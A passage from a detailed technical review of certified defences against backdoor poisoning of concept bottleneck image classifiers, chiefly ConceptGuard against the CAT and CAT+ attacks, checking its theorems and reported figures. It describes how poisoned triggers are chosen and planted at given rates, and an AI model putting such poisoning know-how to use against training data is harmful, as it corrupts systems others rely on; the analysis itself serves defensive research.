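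With about 115 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the median test image could withstand changes to 13 of its 1,024 pixels, and the vote was 62.4% accurate. On MNIST the median was 12 of 784 pixels, at 87.2% accuracy. With 180 classifiers, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.6% against changes to any 24 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested two tabular datasets, where they certified predictions against changes to a median of four of 128 features for temperatures and three of 352 for house prices.

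The image results use a run-off, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023 for Deep Partition Aggregation. After the first vote, each classifier votes again for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. The second vote therefore also counts classifiers that first picked another class. With a single round, the medians were 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST.

The proof holds for any division of the features, but the size of the guarantee depends heavily on the division the defender chooses. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned pixels to the classifiers in turn, so that with 115 classifiers, each received every 115th pixel. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with a random split. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a classifier learns more from pixels spread across the image than from one small patch. On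 the two tabular datasets, where the columns have no natural order, deliberate splits had no consistent advantage over random ones.

### Ignoring meaning or grouping by it

The pixel sum, the hash and the assignment of pixels to groups don't depend on what the items mean. MD5 is no more likely to group "hooked" with "dagger" than with "yellow". Replacing MD5 with other hash functions changed TextGuard's certified accuracy by less than four points for a one-word trigger.

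Suppose a trigger consists of three wing colours and the defender has seven groups. If a hash assigns concepts to groups effectively at random, the three colours fall in three different groups 61% of the time, in two groups 37% and in one group 2%. A five-to-two majority is certain to hold only in the last case. ConceptGuard instead groups concepts by the similarity of their names, which would probably put all three wing colours together, where they could change only one vote.

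That advantage depends on the attacker choosing concepts with similar names. A trigger made of black eyes, a dagger-shaped bill and an unforked tail could still be split across three groups. Grouping by similarity also gives each classifier features that overlap with one another, which is the opposite of what worked for pixels. A classifier given only wing colours may have too little information to tell 200 bird species apart.

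## One classifier for each group of similar concepts

Lai and colleagues released ConceptGuard as a preprint in November 2024, a month after the CAT attack. Because each classifier has little information about a bird, ConceptGuard takes a vote among several.

The defender needs the training data and the names of the concepts, and has to choose how many groups to make. They don't need to know the trigger or the target class, or to have a clean copy of the data.

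### From concept names to groups

The procedure starts with only the concept names. CUB's files contain names such as "has_bill_shape::dagger", which the team rewrote as "Bill shape is dagger". AwA's names are single words, such as "meat" and "forest". Most pairs have no word in common, so an encoder that counts words would give almost every pair a similarity of zero. The team therefore had GPT-4 turn each name into a full sentence. "Meat" became "The animal consumes meat as part of its diet", and "forest" became "The animal inhabits forests".

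The rewriting adds information that the original names lack. GPT-4 had to guess that "meat" is about what the animal eats, not whether people eat it. If GPT-4 writes "consumes" in one sentence and "eats" in another, a word-counting encoder will also miss that both are about diet.

Next, a text encoder such as TF-IDF, Word2Vec or BERT turns each concept's name into an embedding. Lai and colleagues don't say which encoder produced their results. K-means then divides the embeddings into $m$ groups, with every concept in exactly one group. The main experiments use four groups for CUB's 116 concepts and six for AwA's 85, an average of 29 concepts per group on CUB and about 14 on AwA. K-means doesn't make groups of equal size, though, and the paper doesn't list their sizes or members.

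Since this step uses only names, an attacker who edits concept values can't move a concept into another group. But an attacker who knows the names and the encoder could run the same clustering and make a good guess at the groups.

### Training and voting

Write $\mathcal{G}^j(c)$ for the part of a concept list $c$ that belongs to group $j$. Each training example $(x_i, c_i, y_i)$ becomes $m$ shorter examples, one per group, and the training set for group $j$ is

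$$\mathcal{D}^j = \big\{ (x_i,\ \mathcal{G}^j(c_i),\ y_i) \;:\; i = 1, \dots, n \big\}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Every one of these sets contains all the photographs and all the class labels. Only the concept labels differ, so no classifier has to learn from a fraction of the photographs, as in Levine and Feizi's method.

The defender then trains a concept bottleneck model on each set. Model $j$ has its own ResNet-50 encoder $g^j$, which outputs values for the concepts in group $j$ only, and its own predictor $f^j$, which turns those values into a label. All $m$ models have the same design and training settings, except that each predictor has one input per concept in its group.

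To classify a new image, the defender runs it through all the models and counts the labels:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{l}{\arg\max} \ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[ f^j(g^j(x)) = l \big]$$

The bracket counts 1 if model $j$ answers $l$ and 0 otherwise, and the smaller class number again wins a tie.

### An example with twelve concepts

Suppose a model has to tell three kinds of bird apart. Frigatebirds have black eyes, hooked bills and black wings. Grebes have red eyes, dagger-shaped bills and brown wings. Blackbirds have yellow eyes, cone-shaped bills and black wings. The model uses twelve concepts, and k-means has sorted them into an eye group, a bill group and a wing group.

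The attacker's trigger is a single concept, olive eyes, which Lai and colleagues also use in their illustration. The target class is "grebe". The attacker takes 5% of the frigatebirds and blackbirds, sets "eye color is olive" to 1 for each, and changes their labels to "grebe".

The eye classifier then learns that olive eyes mean "grebe". No bird in this collection naturally has olive eyes, so the rule fits the training data perfectly.

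The bill classifier is trained on the same false labels, but its inputs don't show which examples have them, because a poisoned frigatebird has the same bill values as any other frigatebird. In its training set, 95% of frigatebirds have the right label and 5% are labelled "grebe", so its most accurate prediction for a hooked bill is still "frigatebird". The same is true of the wing classifier.

At test time, the attacker writes the trigger over the concept values of a new frigatebird:

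| Group | Concepts, in order | Original values | Values with the trigger | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | color is black, red, olive, yellow | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, **1**, 0 | grebe |
| Bill | shape is dagger, hooked, cone, needle | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | frigatebird |
| Wings | color is black, white, brown; pattern is striped | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | frigatebird |

The vote is two to one for "frigatebird", so the attack fails.

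The attack could easily have succeeded. Blackbirds also have black wings, so the wing classifier might have predicted "blackbird". Each species would then have had one vote, and "grebe" would have won if it had the smallest class number. The defence works only when the unaffected classifiers are accurate enough to agree with each other.

A basic TF-IDF encoder could group some concepts by colour instead of body part. When computed on just these twelve names, it gives "eye color is black" a similarity of 0.74 with "wing color is black" but only 0.25 with "eye color is red", because "black" is a rarer word among them than "eye".

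### Attack success on birds and animals

In the main experiment, Lai and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples with a trigger of 20 concepts on CUB and 17 on AwA. They wrote the trigger directly over the predicted concept values, as in most of their attack tests, so the results don't show how ConceptGuard would handle an altered photograph.

| Dataset | Groups | Attack | Attack success, one ordinary model | Attack success, ConceptGuard |
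|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 4 | CAT | 44.66% | 11.55% |
| CUB | 4 | CAT+ | 89.68% | 17.16% |
| AwA | 6 | CAT | 48.24% | 13.68% |
| AwA | 6 | CAT+ | 63.81% | 9.24% |

These are large reductions, between 72% and 86% of the original success rate. But about one in six birds with the CAT+ trigger are still assigned to the target class, which may be enough for an attacker who can submit several images. For comparison, a clean classifier that got 17% of birds wrong and spread its mistakes evenly over the other species would pick any given wrong species about 0.1% of the time.

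The figures for the ordinary model are less stable than their two-decimal precision implies. In Lai and colleagues' attack paper, CAT+ succeeds 45.37% of the time on AwA, compared with 63.81% here at the same poisoning rate and trigger size. The clean AwA model is also about six points less accurate in the attack paper (84.68% against 90.46%), although both papers describe the same encoder and predictor. Neither paper reports how much results vary between training runs. Even against the lower baselines from the attack paper, ConceptGuard cuts attack success by at least 24 percentage points in all four cases.

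The reason the defence works is less clear. The bird example has one trigger concept, which leaves two classifiers untouched, but the experiment has 20 trigger concepts and four classifiers. CAT and CAT+ pick those concepts by how they relate to the target class, not by name, so the trigger could reach all four groups. Lai and colleagues suggest that splitting the concepts breaks up the trigger's pattern, which makes the models less likely to memorise it. That is plausible, but the same explanation would apply to random groups. The paper doesn't compare its groups with random ones of the same size, so the experiment supports splitting the concepts but doesn't show whether grouping them by similar names helps. Results also change a lot with the number of groups, and the paper doesn't explain why the main experiment uses four and six.

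The tie rule may have inflated the attack's success. The attack paper targets class 0, which wins every tie, and the ConceptGuard experiment probably does the same. With four classifiers, a two–two split would then count as a successful attack, and so would a single vote for the target if the other three classifiers each voted for a different class. A defender could avoid this by refusing to answer when there is a tie.

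### Other target classes

The strength of CAT and CAT+ varies a lot between classes, so Lai and colleagues repeated the CUB experiment with 13 other target classes. With ConceptGuard, CAT succeeded between 4.5% and 25.3% of the time, with an average of 13.6%, and CAT+ between 9.5% and 30.5%, with an average of 16.3%. Both averages are close to the main result.

The figures for undefended models in the same comparison have two problems. The first is that the comparison seems to set undefended models with 10% poisoning against defended models with 5%. The paper gives the rate for the undefended models as 5%, but their clean accuracies and most of their attack success rates are identical to those that Lai and colleagues report for a 10% rate in the attack paper. The models with ConceptGuard are around 80% accurate on clean images, which fits a 5% rate.

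The second problem is that nine of the 26 undefended success rates appear to belong to the wrong class. In the attack paper, those same figures appear next to a neighbouring target class:

| Target class | Attack | No defence, ConceptGuard paper | Class with that figure in the attack paper | No defence, attack paper's figure for this class | With ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | CAT | 35.48% | 28 | 0.52% | 17.24% |
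| 32 | CAT+ | 17.87% | 28 | 2.32% | 9.52% |
| 40 | CAT+ | 23.77% | 44 | 10.40% | 12.49% |
| 48 | CAT+ | 95.11% | 52 | 4.51% | 22.14% |
| 80 | CAT+ | 75.83% | 84 | 3.71% | 11.85% |
| 88 | CAT+ | 72.71% | 92 | 32.44% | 25.02% |
| 96 | CAT+ | 62.16% | 100 | 11.64% | 14.78% |
| 104 | CAT | 53.02% | 108 | 1.07% | 12.80% |
| 104 | CAT+ | 40.42% | 112 | 0.07% | 16.03% |

In all nine cases, the ConceptGuard paper reports a higher attack success rate without a defence than the attack paper does, which makes the defence look more effective. With the attack paper's figures, ConceptGuard would lower attack success in only one case and raise it in the other eight. For class 48, CAT+'s success rate would rise from 4.51% without a defence to 22.14% with ConceptGuard.

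The comparison can't support the paper's claim that ConceptGuard reduces attack success across all target classes. It also doesn't prove that ConceptGuard makes weak attacks stronger, because the defended figures might come from the neighbouring classes too, in which case only the class numbers are wrong. The main results for CUB and AwA don't depend on this comparison.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

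Lai and colleagues also report clean accuracy for each group classifier and for the vote:

| Dataset | Attack | One ordinary model | Single group classifiers | Their average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | None | 81.65% | 77.61–81.34% | 78.78% | 83.03% |
| CUB | CAT | 78.01% | 72.30–77.05% | 74.20% | 78.75% |
| CUB | CAT+ | 78.66% | 72.01–76.70% | 73.96% | 78.56% |
| AwA | None | 90.46% | 88.67–89.85% | 89.28% | 91.30% |
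| AwA | CAT | 87.86% | 86.13–87.51% | 86.89% | 90.20% |
| AwA | CAT+ | 88.32% | 86.44–87.81% | 86.97% | 90.21% |

The last two AwA figures for the vote are uncertain. They come from the paper's breakdown by classifier, but its main results list 91.20% and 91.21%. One of the two sets probably contains a typo. Poisoning reduces the vote's accuracy on AwA by about one point if the lower figures are right, and hardly at all if the higher ones are.

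For CUB under CAT+, the paper also gives two clean accuracies for the ordinary model, 78.66% and 78.86%. Both are slightly above the vote's 78.56%, so in this one case the defence lowers accuracy. The difference is too small to matter, but the appendix describes the change from 78.86% to 78.56% as an increase.

#### Why the vote beats its members

In every row, the vote is more accurate than the best single group classifier. Voting helps when classifiers make different mistakes. If two classifiers recognise a frigatebird and two others don't, the two wrong answers will often differ because there are 199 wrong species to choose from, so two correct votes can be enough to win.

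If the four CUB classifiers were each right 78.8% of the time, made their mistakes independently and never agreed on a wrong answer, at least two would be right on about 97% of the images, and the vote would be correct on all of those. The actual vote was correct on 83%. So the classifiers mostly fail on the same photographs, probably because some pictures are poor and some species look alike whichever part of the bird one examines.

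Lai and colleagues write that the improvement comes from correcting the errors of individual classifiers and is more than simple aggregation. However, ConceptGuard's final step is a majority vote, and they report no test that could separate the two explanations. Four ordinary models, each trained on all 116 concepts from a different random start, would probably also be more accurate than a single one if they voted. Without that comparison, the gain from 81.65% to 83.03% doesn't rule out that grouping the concepts lowers accuracy and voting makes up for the loss.

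#### How a quarter of the concepts can be enough

The single classifiers are surprisingly accurate. On CUB, an average group has a quarter of the concepts, yet its classifier is only about three points less accurate than a model with all of them. On AwA, an average group has a sixth of the concepts, and its classifier is about one point less accurate.

Real attributes may overlap so much that a few dozen are enough to identify most species. Another possible reason is concept leakage, where the value for "wing color is black" may also carry information about the bill or the background. A classifier meant to use only wing concepts would then have access to more information than the concept names suggest. Lai and colleagues don't check for this. They could do so by training each predictor on the true concept labels, which are all zeros and ones and can't carry extra information, and measuring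 how far accuracy falls.

Leakage would also weaken the claim that ConceptGuard keeps the model easy to interpret. A user can still read each classifier's concept values and see which classifiers voted for the winning label, but this explanation is accurate only to the extent that the values represent the concepts they are named after.

The same limit that restrains an attacker also makes a user's corrections less powerful. Fixing one wrong concept value affects only one classifier, so it can change only one vote.

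#### The false labels reach every group

The attack lowers the accuracy of all the classifiers, including any that never see a trigger concept. On CUB, CAT lowered the clean accuracy of the four group classifiers by 4.1 to 5.4 points, and CAT+ lowered it by 4.5 to 5.7. On AwA, all six classifiers lost 1.1 to 3.4 points.

As with TextGuard, grouping can keep the trigger out of some training sets but leaves the false labels in all of them.

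### The cost of training several models

Lai and colleagues say that the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. Training the CUB defence therefore takes about four times as much computation as training one ordinary model, and training the AwA defence takes about six times as much. The same multiples apply after training, because every new image has to pass through every encoder. They list this as a limitation for systems that must respond in real time or have little computing power, but they don't report any running times.

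The encoders account for almost all of the computation. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million adjustable weights, while a CUB predictor with 29 inputs, 512 hidden units and 200 outputs has fewer than 120,000.

Each classifier should have its own encoder, because a single encoder trained on all 116 concepts would learn from the false values of the trigger concepts, and those values could then influence its output for every other concept. All the classifiers would depend on the poisoned labels, and the counting argument would no longer apply, because it needs the classifiers for untouched groups to stay the same. Sharing one encoder and splitting only the predictors would take much less compute, but it would be safe only if the defender trained the encoder on concept labels that they trust.

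The attacker needs far less time to prepare. Lai and colleagues report that choosing 20 trigger concepts on CUB took about two seconds with CAT and 29 seconds with CAT+.

### Later versions, code and replications

The ConceptGuard paper appears to have no later version, public code or independent replication. Lai's co-author Yu Huang has a web page for the paper that links to the text and a citation but not to any code.

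The defence also appears as a prototype in an appendix to an August 2025 copy of Lai and colleagues' attack paper. The appendix doesn't count as a second test, because its CUB figures for four groups match ConceptGuard's to two decimal places. The table of contents in the April 2026 journal version still lists the defence as a demo. In both versions, Lai and colleagues promise to release code for the experiments after publication.

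The paper gives the network design and training settings, so another team could rebuild the general method. To reproduce the same groups, they would also need to know the text encoder, the wording of all 85 AwA sentences and the starting point for k-means.

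## What the guarantee covers

ConceptGuard's theorem gives each input a certified size $\sigma$, which is half the winner's lead in votes when the data is untampered, after applying the tie rule and rounding down. Lai and colleagues derive the theorem by applying the counting argument for split training data to concept groups.

If the trigger has at most $\sigma$ concepts, the poisoned ensemble gives the triggered input the same label that a clean ensemble gives the original input. This is supposed to hold for every choice of trigger concepts, target class, poisoning rate and training method. It depends on three premises:

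- Each concept belongs to one group, so a trigger of $k$ concepts affects at most $k$ groups.
- A group without trigger concepts produces the same classifier as it would with clean training data.
- The trigger reaches a classifier only through the concepts in that classifier's group.

### A limit of half the number of groups

K-means puts every concept in exactly one group, so the premise about $k$ concepts and $k$ groups is true. But the resulting certified size $\sigma$ is very small. With $m$ classifiers, the winner can't lead by more than $m$ votes, so $\sigma$ can't exceed $m/2$. This limit is 2 for four groups, 3 for six and 5 for ten.

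The tie rule lowers the limit further for every class except the lowest-numbered one, because a tie goes to the class with the smaller number. If all four classifiers answer "grebe" and an attacker flips two of them to a species with a smaller class number, the vote is tied and the attacker's species wins.

| Vote among four classifiers | Certified size if the winner is the lowest-numbered class | Certified size for any other winner |
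|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 1 | 1, or 0 if the odd vote is for a lower-numbered class |
| 2–1–1 or 2–2 | 0 | 0 |

Lai and colleagues tested triggers of 12 to 23 concepts on CUB and 17 on AwA, using three to ten groups. The theorem covers none of these attacks. To cover a trigger of 20 concepts, a defender would normally need at least 41 classifiers that all agree. Each classifier would then get fewer than three of CUB's 116 concepts on average, and would have to identify the right one of 200 species from those.

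The paper's second theorem can certify more images. The first theorem treats each image separately, so it allows for an attacker who corrupts different groups on different images, but a real trigger always affects the same groups. The second theorem therefore counts, for every possible set of $k$ affected groups, the correctly classified images whose label would not change, and uses the lowest count.

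Suppose there are two photographs of an albatross, and "albatross" is the lowest-numbered class, so it wins ties. On the first photograph, groups 1 and 2 vote for "albatross" and groups 3 and 4 vote for two different other species. On the second, groups 3 and 4 vote for "albatross" and groups 1 and 2 vote for two different other species. "Albatross" leads by one vote on each photograph, so each has a certified size of 0. But an attacker who corrupts one group can change the label of at most one of the photographs, so the joint certified accuracy is 50%.

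This doesn't help with the triggers in the experiments, because there is no way to choose 20 groups out of four. Lai and colleagues' pseudocode starts the certified accuracy at 100% and lowers it while checking each set of groups. With no sets to check, it would return 100%. The correct worst-case value is zero, since a trigger of 20 concepts could affect all four groups and change every vote.

### Counting affected groups instead of concepts

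The proof uses the trigger size only to bound $a$, the number of affected groups. The vote is safe whenever $a \le \sigma$, however many concepts the trigger has. This version of the guarantee can cover large triggers, because $a$ may be much smaller than $k$.

An average CUB group has 29 concepts, so a 20-concept trigger could fit inside one. The theorem would then cover every image with a 4–0 vote and some with a 3–1 vote. If the trigger were spread over two groups, the theorem would cover only images with a unanimous vote for the lowest-numbered class, and with three or four affected groups it would cover none. On AwA, a 17-concept trigger would be too large for one average group. With two of the six groups affected, the theorem would cover only images with a 6–0 vote, or a 5–1 vote where the single vote went to a higher-numbered class than the winner.

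If 116 concepts were split into four equal groups, 20 concepts chosen at random would include at least one from each group more than 99% of the time. CAT and CAT+ don't choose trigger concepts at random, so their triggers may be concentrated in fewer groups. Lai and colleagues don't list the trigger concepts or the groups, so the number of groups affected in their experiments is unknown.

A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't calculate $a$, but they can still make a conditional claim, such as "no trigger made only of wing concepts can change this answer". Such claims would be more useful if the groups matched the routes an attacker could use, which would mean grouping concepts by their source instead of their names. For example, if a different contractor labelled each group and none of them could change the species labels, one dishonest contractor could affect only one group,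 even by altering every concept in it.

### Which training data count as clean

The theorem compares an ensemble trained on the poisoned data with one trained on what Lai and colleagues call the original dataset without any trigger. The proof requires an unaffected group to have the same training data in both cases. Under CAT, the group's training data differs because the attacker also changes class labels, and every group's training set includes all the class labels.

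Joint training uses the species labels to adjust both the encoder and the predictor, so the false labels affect both. All $m$ classifiers can then differ from their clean versions, so the counting argument does not limit how many votes change.

One way to repair the theorem is to use the kind of reference dataset that Pei and colleagues use for TextGuard, which contains the false labels but not the trigger. The theorem is then valid but weaker, because the ensemble used for comparison was also trained on false labels.

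The other option is to cover only the variant of CAT that leaves class labels unchanged, which Lai and colleagues call a clean-label attack. This attack can poison only images of the target class, which make up about 0.5% of CUB for an average species. The published tests of ConceptGuard use poisoning rates of 2% to 10% and changed labels.

The counting argument also depends on repeatable training, which Pei and colleagues ensure by fixing the random seed. Lai and colleagues state that any training algorithm can be used and don't require it to be repeatable, so two training runs on the same clean data could produce different votes.

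The accuracy of the CUB group classifiers suggests that the false labels do have an effect. If a group had no trigger concepts and the premise held for the original labels, its classifier's clean accuracy wouldn't change at all. Yet all four classifiers lost accuracy under both attacks:

| Group classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Loss under CAT | Loss under CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.61% | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |
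| 2 | 78.49% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 81.34% | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 4 | 77.67% | 5.4 points | 5.7 points |

The losses are similar across groups and attacks, although CAT and CAT+ choose their trigger concepts differently. False labels would produce this pattern because every group receives the same ones. If edited concepts were the main cause, groups with more trigger concepts should have larger losses.

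This evidence isn't conclusive. With 20 trigger concepts and four groups, every group may have contained at least one, leaving no unaffected group to test the premise on. Some of the change could also come from random differences between training runs. A direct test would be to relabel 5% of the examples, leave all concept values unchanged and retrain the four classifiers. If the classifiers lost about as much accuracy as before, the labels would be the likely cause.

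### Triggers that arrive through the image

The theorem starts from a list of concept values, not an image. If the attacker overwrites only eye concepts in that list, the bill classifier's input doesn't change.

A real attacker usually has to submit a photograph, and every group's encoder takes the whole photograph as input. Suppose the attacker alters a photograph so that the eye encoder predicts olive eyes. The same alteration can change the outputs of the bill and wing encoders. The theorem assumes the bill and wing groups' votes are fixed because those groups contain no trigger concepts, but the alteration may change their votes too.

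Poisoned training images would cause a bigger problem. An attacker could paste a yellow sticker onto some training photographs and relabel them "grebe" without editing any concept values. This trigger contains no concepts, so its size is zero and even the narrowest win would seem safe. But all the encoders are trained on images that pair the sticker with the label "grebe". In joint training, each encoder can learn to pass that information to its predictor through small changes in its concept values, a form of concept leakage, and every classifier could then vote for "grebe".

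Lai and colleagues exclude this case because their attacker never edits an image. That restriction is reasonable for studying concept-level attacks, but someone who can change a dataset's labels can often change its images too. They may not need to, since the attack in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* only relabels photographs that already show a chosen concept. If someone used that method against ConceptGuard, every encoder would detect the concept.

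### How much the theorem could certify

Lai and colleagues define certified accuracy and describe two ways to compute it, but they don't report any values. Where they discuss certified guarantees, they cite the drop of more than 70% in attack success. That figure comes from tests on two particular attacks, so it isn't a guarantee about any others.

The other reported figures allow a rough estimate of certified sizes on CUB with clean training data. The four group classifiers average 78.8% accuracy, or 3.15 correct votes per image, and the ensemble's accuracy is 83.0%. An image that the ensemble gets wrong has at most two correct votes, so the average can reach 3.15 only if all four classifiers are right on at least 32% of the images. Those images have a certified size of at least 1.

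If the theorem's premises held, certified accuracy against a one-concept trigger would be between 32% and 83%. Against a two-concept trigger it would be close to zero, because only the lowest-numbered class can have a certified size of 2, and that class accounts for about one bird in 200.

### Certifying by flipping concepts at random

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an image generator that has a layer of named concepts. For each test picture, they flip each concept independently with a fixed probability, generate a new picture from the result and classify it. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the most common label as the final answer.

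An attacker who flips one concept changes how often each random pattern occurs, but only by a limited factor. If the flip probability is 20%, the concept has its original value in 80% of the runs before the attack and in only 20% after it.

Now suppose a label wins 95% of the runs before the attack. In the worst case, those wins include all the patterns that the attack makes rarer. The label then keeps 20 points from those patterns. Its other 15 points come from patterns that become four times as common, so they grow to 60. The label still wins 80% of the runs, which means no single flip can defeat it. Any label that wins more than 87.5% of the runs is safe against one flip. (The actual method also allows for the error from using only 1,000 runs.)

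With a concept bottleneck model and 15 CUB concepts, the guarantee covered an average of at most 0.002 concept flips per bird picture, so hardly any picture was guaranteed safe against even one. The guarantee covered much more with the same type of model on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten broad classes and 18 concepts. The average there was between 1.0 and 3.1 flips, depending on the flip probability. The bird model was already fragile, since flipping one randomly chosen concept changed its answer on 45% of the bird pictures, compared with none of the RIVAL-10 pictures.

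The certificate applies to a finished model and requires no assumptions about its training data. A planted trigger that needs only two flips couldn't change the model's answer to a picture certified for three. But the certificate doesn't rule out that poisoning has already changed the model's answer to the untriggered picture.

Because the flips happen before the generator produces the image, the classifier receives an altered one. The certificate therefore doesn't depend on ConceptGuard's assumption that a trigger stays within its own group. However, it applies only to generated images, and the only concept bottleneck models Zhang and colleagues tested add a concept layer to an already trained network. They use the method mainly to compare models, not to defend them.

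### Certifying with f-divergences

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, deal with poisoned training data directly. They set four limits on the attacker: how many training examples it may alter, how far it may change each example's features, whether it may change the example's label, and how far it may change the test input.

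The defender trains many classifiers, each on a random sample of the data with random noise added, and averages their answers. An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_f(\nu' \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{d\nu'}{d\nu}\right) \right]$$

The ratio in the brackets compares the probability of an outcome under the two distributions, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. $\nu$ is the distribution of the noisy samples and test inputs without an attack, and $\nu'$ is their distribution with one. If the divergence is small, the attack can't change the averaged answer by much.

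Suppose an attacker alters 1% of the training examples without changing labels, and each classifier trains on 100 randomly drawn examples. On average, one of the 100 is poisoned, and 37% of the samples contain none. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation twice as large as the biggest change the attacker may make to a training example or test input. For total variation, an f-divergence that measures the largest possible change in the probability of any event, the bound is

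$$\sum_{s=0}^{100} \binom{100}{s}\, 0.01^{s}\, 0.99^{100-s} \left[ 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s+1}}{4}\right) - 1 \right] \approx 0.27$$

where $s$ is the number of poisoned examples in a sample and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack can therefore move any label's share of the vote by at most 27 percentage points, and a lead of more than 54 points is safe.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at telling 1s from 7s stayed above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images and the test image but not the labels. An earlier defence called RAB, which adds noise but doesn't sample the data, certified almost nothing when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images.

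The framework also covers changed labels, which ConceptGuard's theorem does not. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain random sampling only with two classes. With this noise, the guarantees for classifying 1s and 7s extended to attacks on up to 3.5% of the training set.

In principle, the four budgets can describe CAT if flipped concepts count as changes to the features. Rose and Oprea don't test their method on concept models, and it would probably give a weak guarantee on CUB. A random sample of 200 images would contain only about one per species. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the sample would contain ten poisoned examples on average, and fewer than one in 28,000 such samples would have none.

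## When grouping isolates the trigger and when it does not

None of these guarantees covers the 20-concept triggers in the ConceptGuard experiments, but grouping still cut attack success there by more than 70%. Two explanations are plausible, and each requires a different kind of group.

### Isolation and dilution

Grouping isolates the trigger when all of its concepts fall into one group or very few. The classifiers for those groups learn the full backdoor, but the other classifiers, which are trained without the trigger, outvote them. If the concepts are spread across many groups, the trigger is diluted, and every classifier learns a part too small to set off the backdoor reliably.

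With 20 trigger concepts and four groups, isolation works best when one group has all 20, and dilution works best when each group has five. Splitting the concepts evenly between two groups would be bad for both isolation and dilution, because two votes out of four can be enough to win and ten concepts can make a strong trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a ten-concept CAT+ trigger succeeded against an undefended model about half the time.

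A defender should group the concepts that an attacker is likely to use together if the defence relies on isolation, and separate them if it relies on dilution, much as Hammoudeh and Lowd gave neighbouring pixels to different classifiers. Grouping concepts by similar names makes sense only for isolation.

Lai and colleagues use both explanations, isolation and dilution. They write in their introduction that ConceptGuard "isolates potential triggers", and their olive-eyes example works that way. They also make two arguments about dilution. In their method section, they write that grouping reduces the risk because an attack's strength depends on its trigger size, and they credit their main result to the disruption of the trigger's pattern.

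The main CUB result is consistent with both explanations. CAT+ succeeded 17.16% of the time against four groups, where two votes for the target were probably enough for the attack to succeed because of the tie rule.

- Under isolation, one classifier always votes for the target when it sees the trigger. The attack wins if the other three give three different answers. The ensemble gets 21% of ordinary images wrong after this attack, so that much disagreement on 17% of images is believable.
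- Under dilution, suppose each classifier falls for its share of the trigger 19% of the time, independently of the others. At least two would then do so on about 17% of images.

The result does rule out two classifiers that always fall for the trigger, because the attack would then succeed every time.

### How often chance isolates a trigger

Neither attack uses concept names to choose a trigger. For CAT, Lai and colleagues fit a logistic regression to equal numbers of examples from the target class and from other classes, then take the concepts whose coefficients are closest to zero. These concepts matter least for recognising the target class, so changes to them should attract less attention.

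CAT+ adds one concept at a time. At each step it tries setting each concept to zero or one and keeps the choice with the highest score:

$$Z = \frac{p - p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)/p}$$

Here $p_0$ is the target class's share of the training data, and $p$ is the probability of the target class given the chosen concept value. If the target class makes up 0.5% of the data but 5% of the birds with that value, the score is 0.045/0.0995 = 0.45. If it makes up 2% of those birds, the score is 0.06.

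Since names play no part in either rule, a random trigger is a reasonable starting point. Suppose an attacker draws 20 of the 116 CUB concepts at random, and each of the four groups has 29. The first trigger concept misses a given group with probability 87/116, the second with probability 86/115, and so on:

$$\frac{87}{116} \times \frac{86}{115} \times \cdots \times \frac{68}{97} \approx 0.0017$$

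A given group therefore avoids the trigger about 0.17% of the time, or once in 600 draws. The chance that two groups avoid it is below one in a million, but the vote-counting argument normally needs three of the four groups to avoid it.

Using more groups doesn't help much to isolate the trigger. With ten groups, a random 20-concept trigger still has concepts in nine of them on average. On AwA, with 17 trigger concepts out of 85 and six groups, a given group of 14 concepts contains no trigger concepts about 3% of the time.

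The 0.17% figure applies to any set of 29 concepts, whether the defender chose them by name or at random. If the attacker chooses trigger concepts without regard to their names, grouping by name isolates the trigger no better than grouping at random. Isolating a trigger this large therefore requires the trigger concepts to have similar names far more often than they would by chance.

### How attack success varies with the settings

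On CUB, Lai and colleagues also varied the number of groups, the trigger size, the poisoning rate and the target class. The table gives the range of attack success with ConceptGuard as each setting varies while the others keep their values from the main experiment (four groups, 20 trigger concepts, a 5% poisoning rate and the original target class).

| Setting that changes | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|
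| None (main result) | 11.55% | 17.16% |
| 3 to 10 groups | 10.22–30.78% | 16.64–42.75% |
| 12 to 23 trigger concepts | 10.91–25.56% | 17.16–42.37% |
| Poisoning rate of 2% to 10% | 11.55–38.50% | 11.78–34.21% |
| 13 other target classes | 4.49–25.31% | 9.52–30.52% |

The main result is typical of the target classes but is near the low end of the ranges for the other settings. The defence therefore looks better with four groups, 20 concepts and a 5% rate than it would with most of the alternatives.

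#### Number of groups

The next table shows attack success for each number of groups. One group means no defence.

| Groups | CUB 5%: CAT | CUB 5%: CAT+ | CUB 10%: CAT | CUB 10%: CAT+ | AwA 5%: CAT | AwA 5%: CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.66% | 89.68% | 60.48% | 92.40% | 48.24% | 63.81% |
| 3 | 30.78% | 42.75% | 41.67% | 57.46% | 28.84% | 57.56% |
| 4 | 11.55% | 17.16% | 38.50% | 34.21% | **48.77%** | 5.36% |
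| 5 | 25.95% | 16.64% | 29.55% | 28.24% | 10.54% | **67.54%** |
| 6 | 23.84% | 20.12% | 29.55% | 28.78% | 13.68% | 9.24% |
| 7 | 15.41% | 24.50% | 23.70% | 49.01% | 17.71% | 5.66% |
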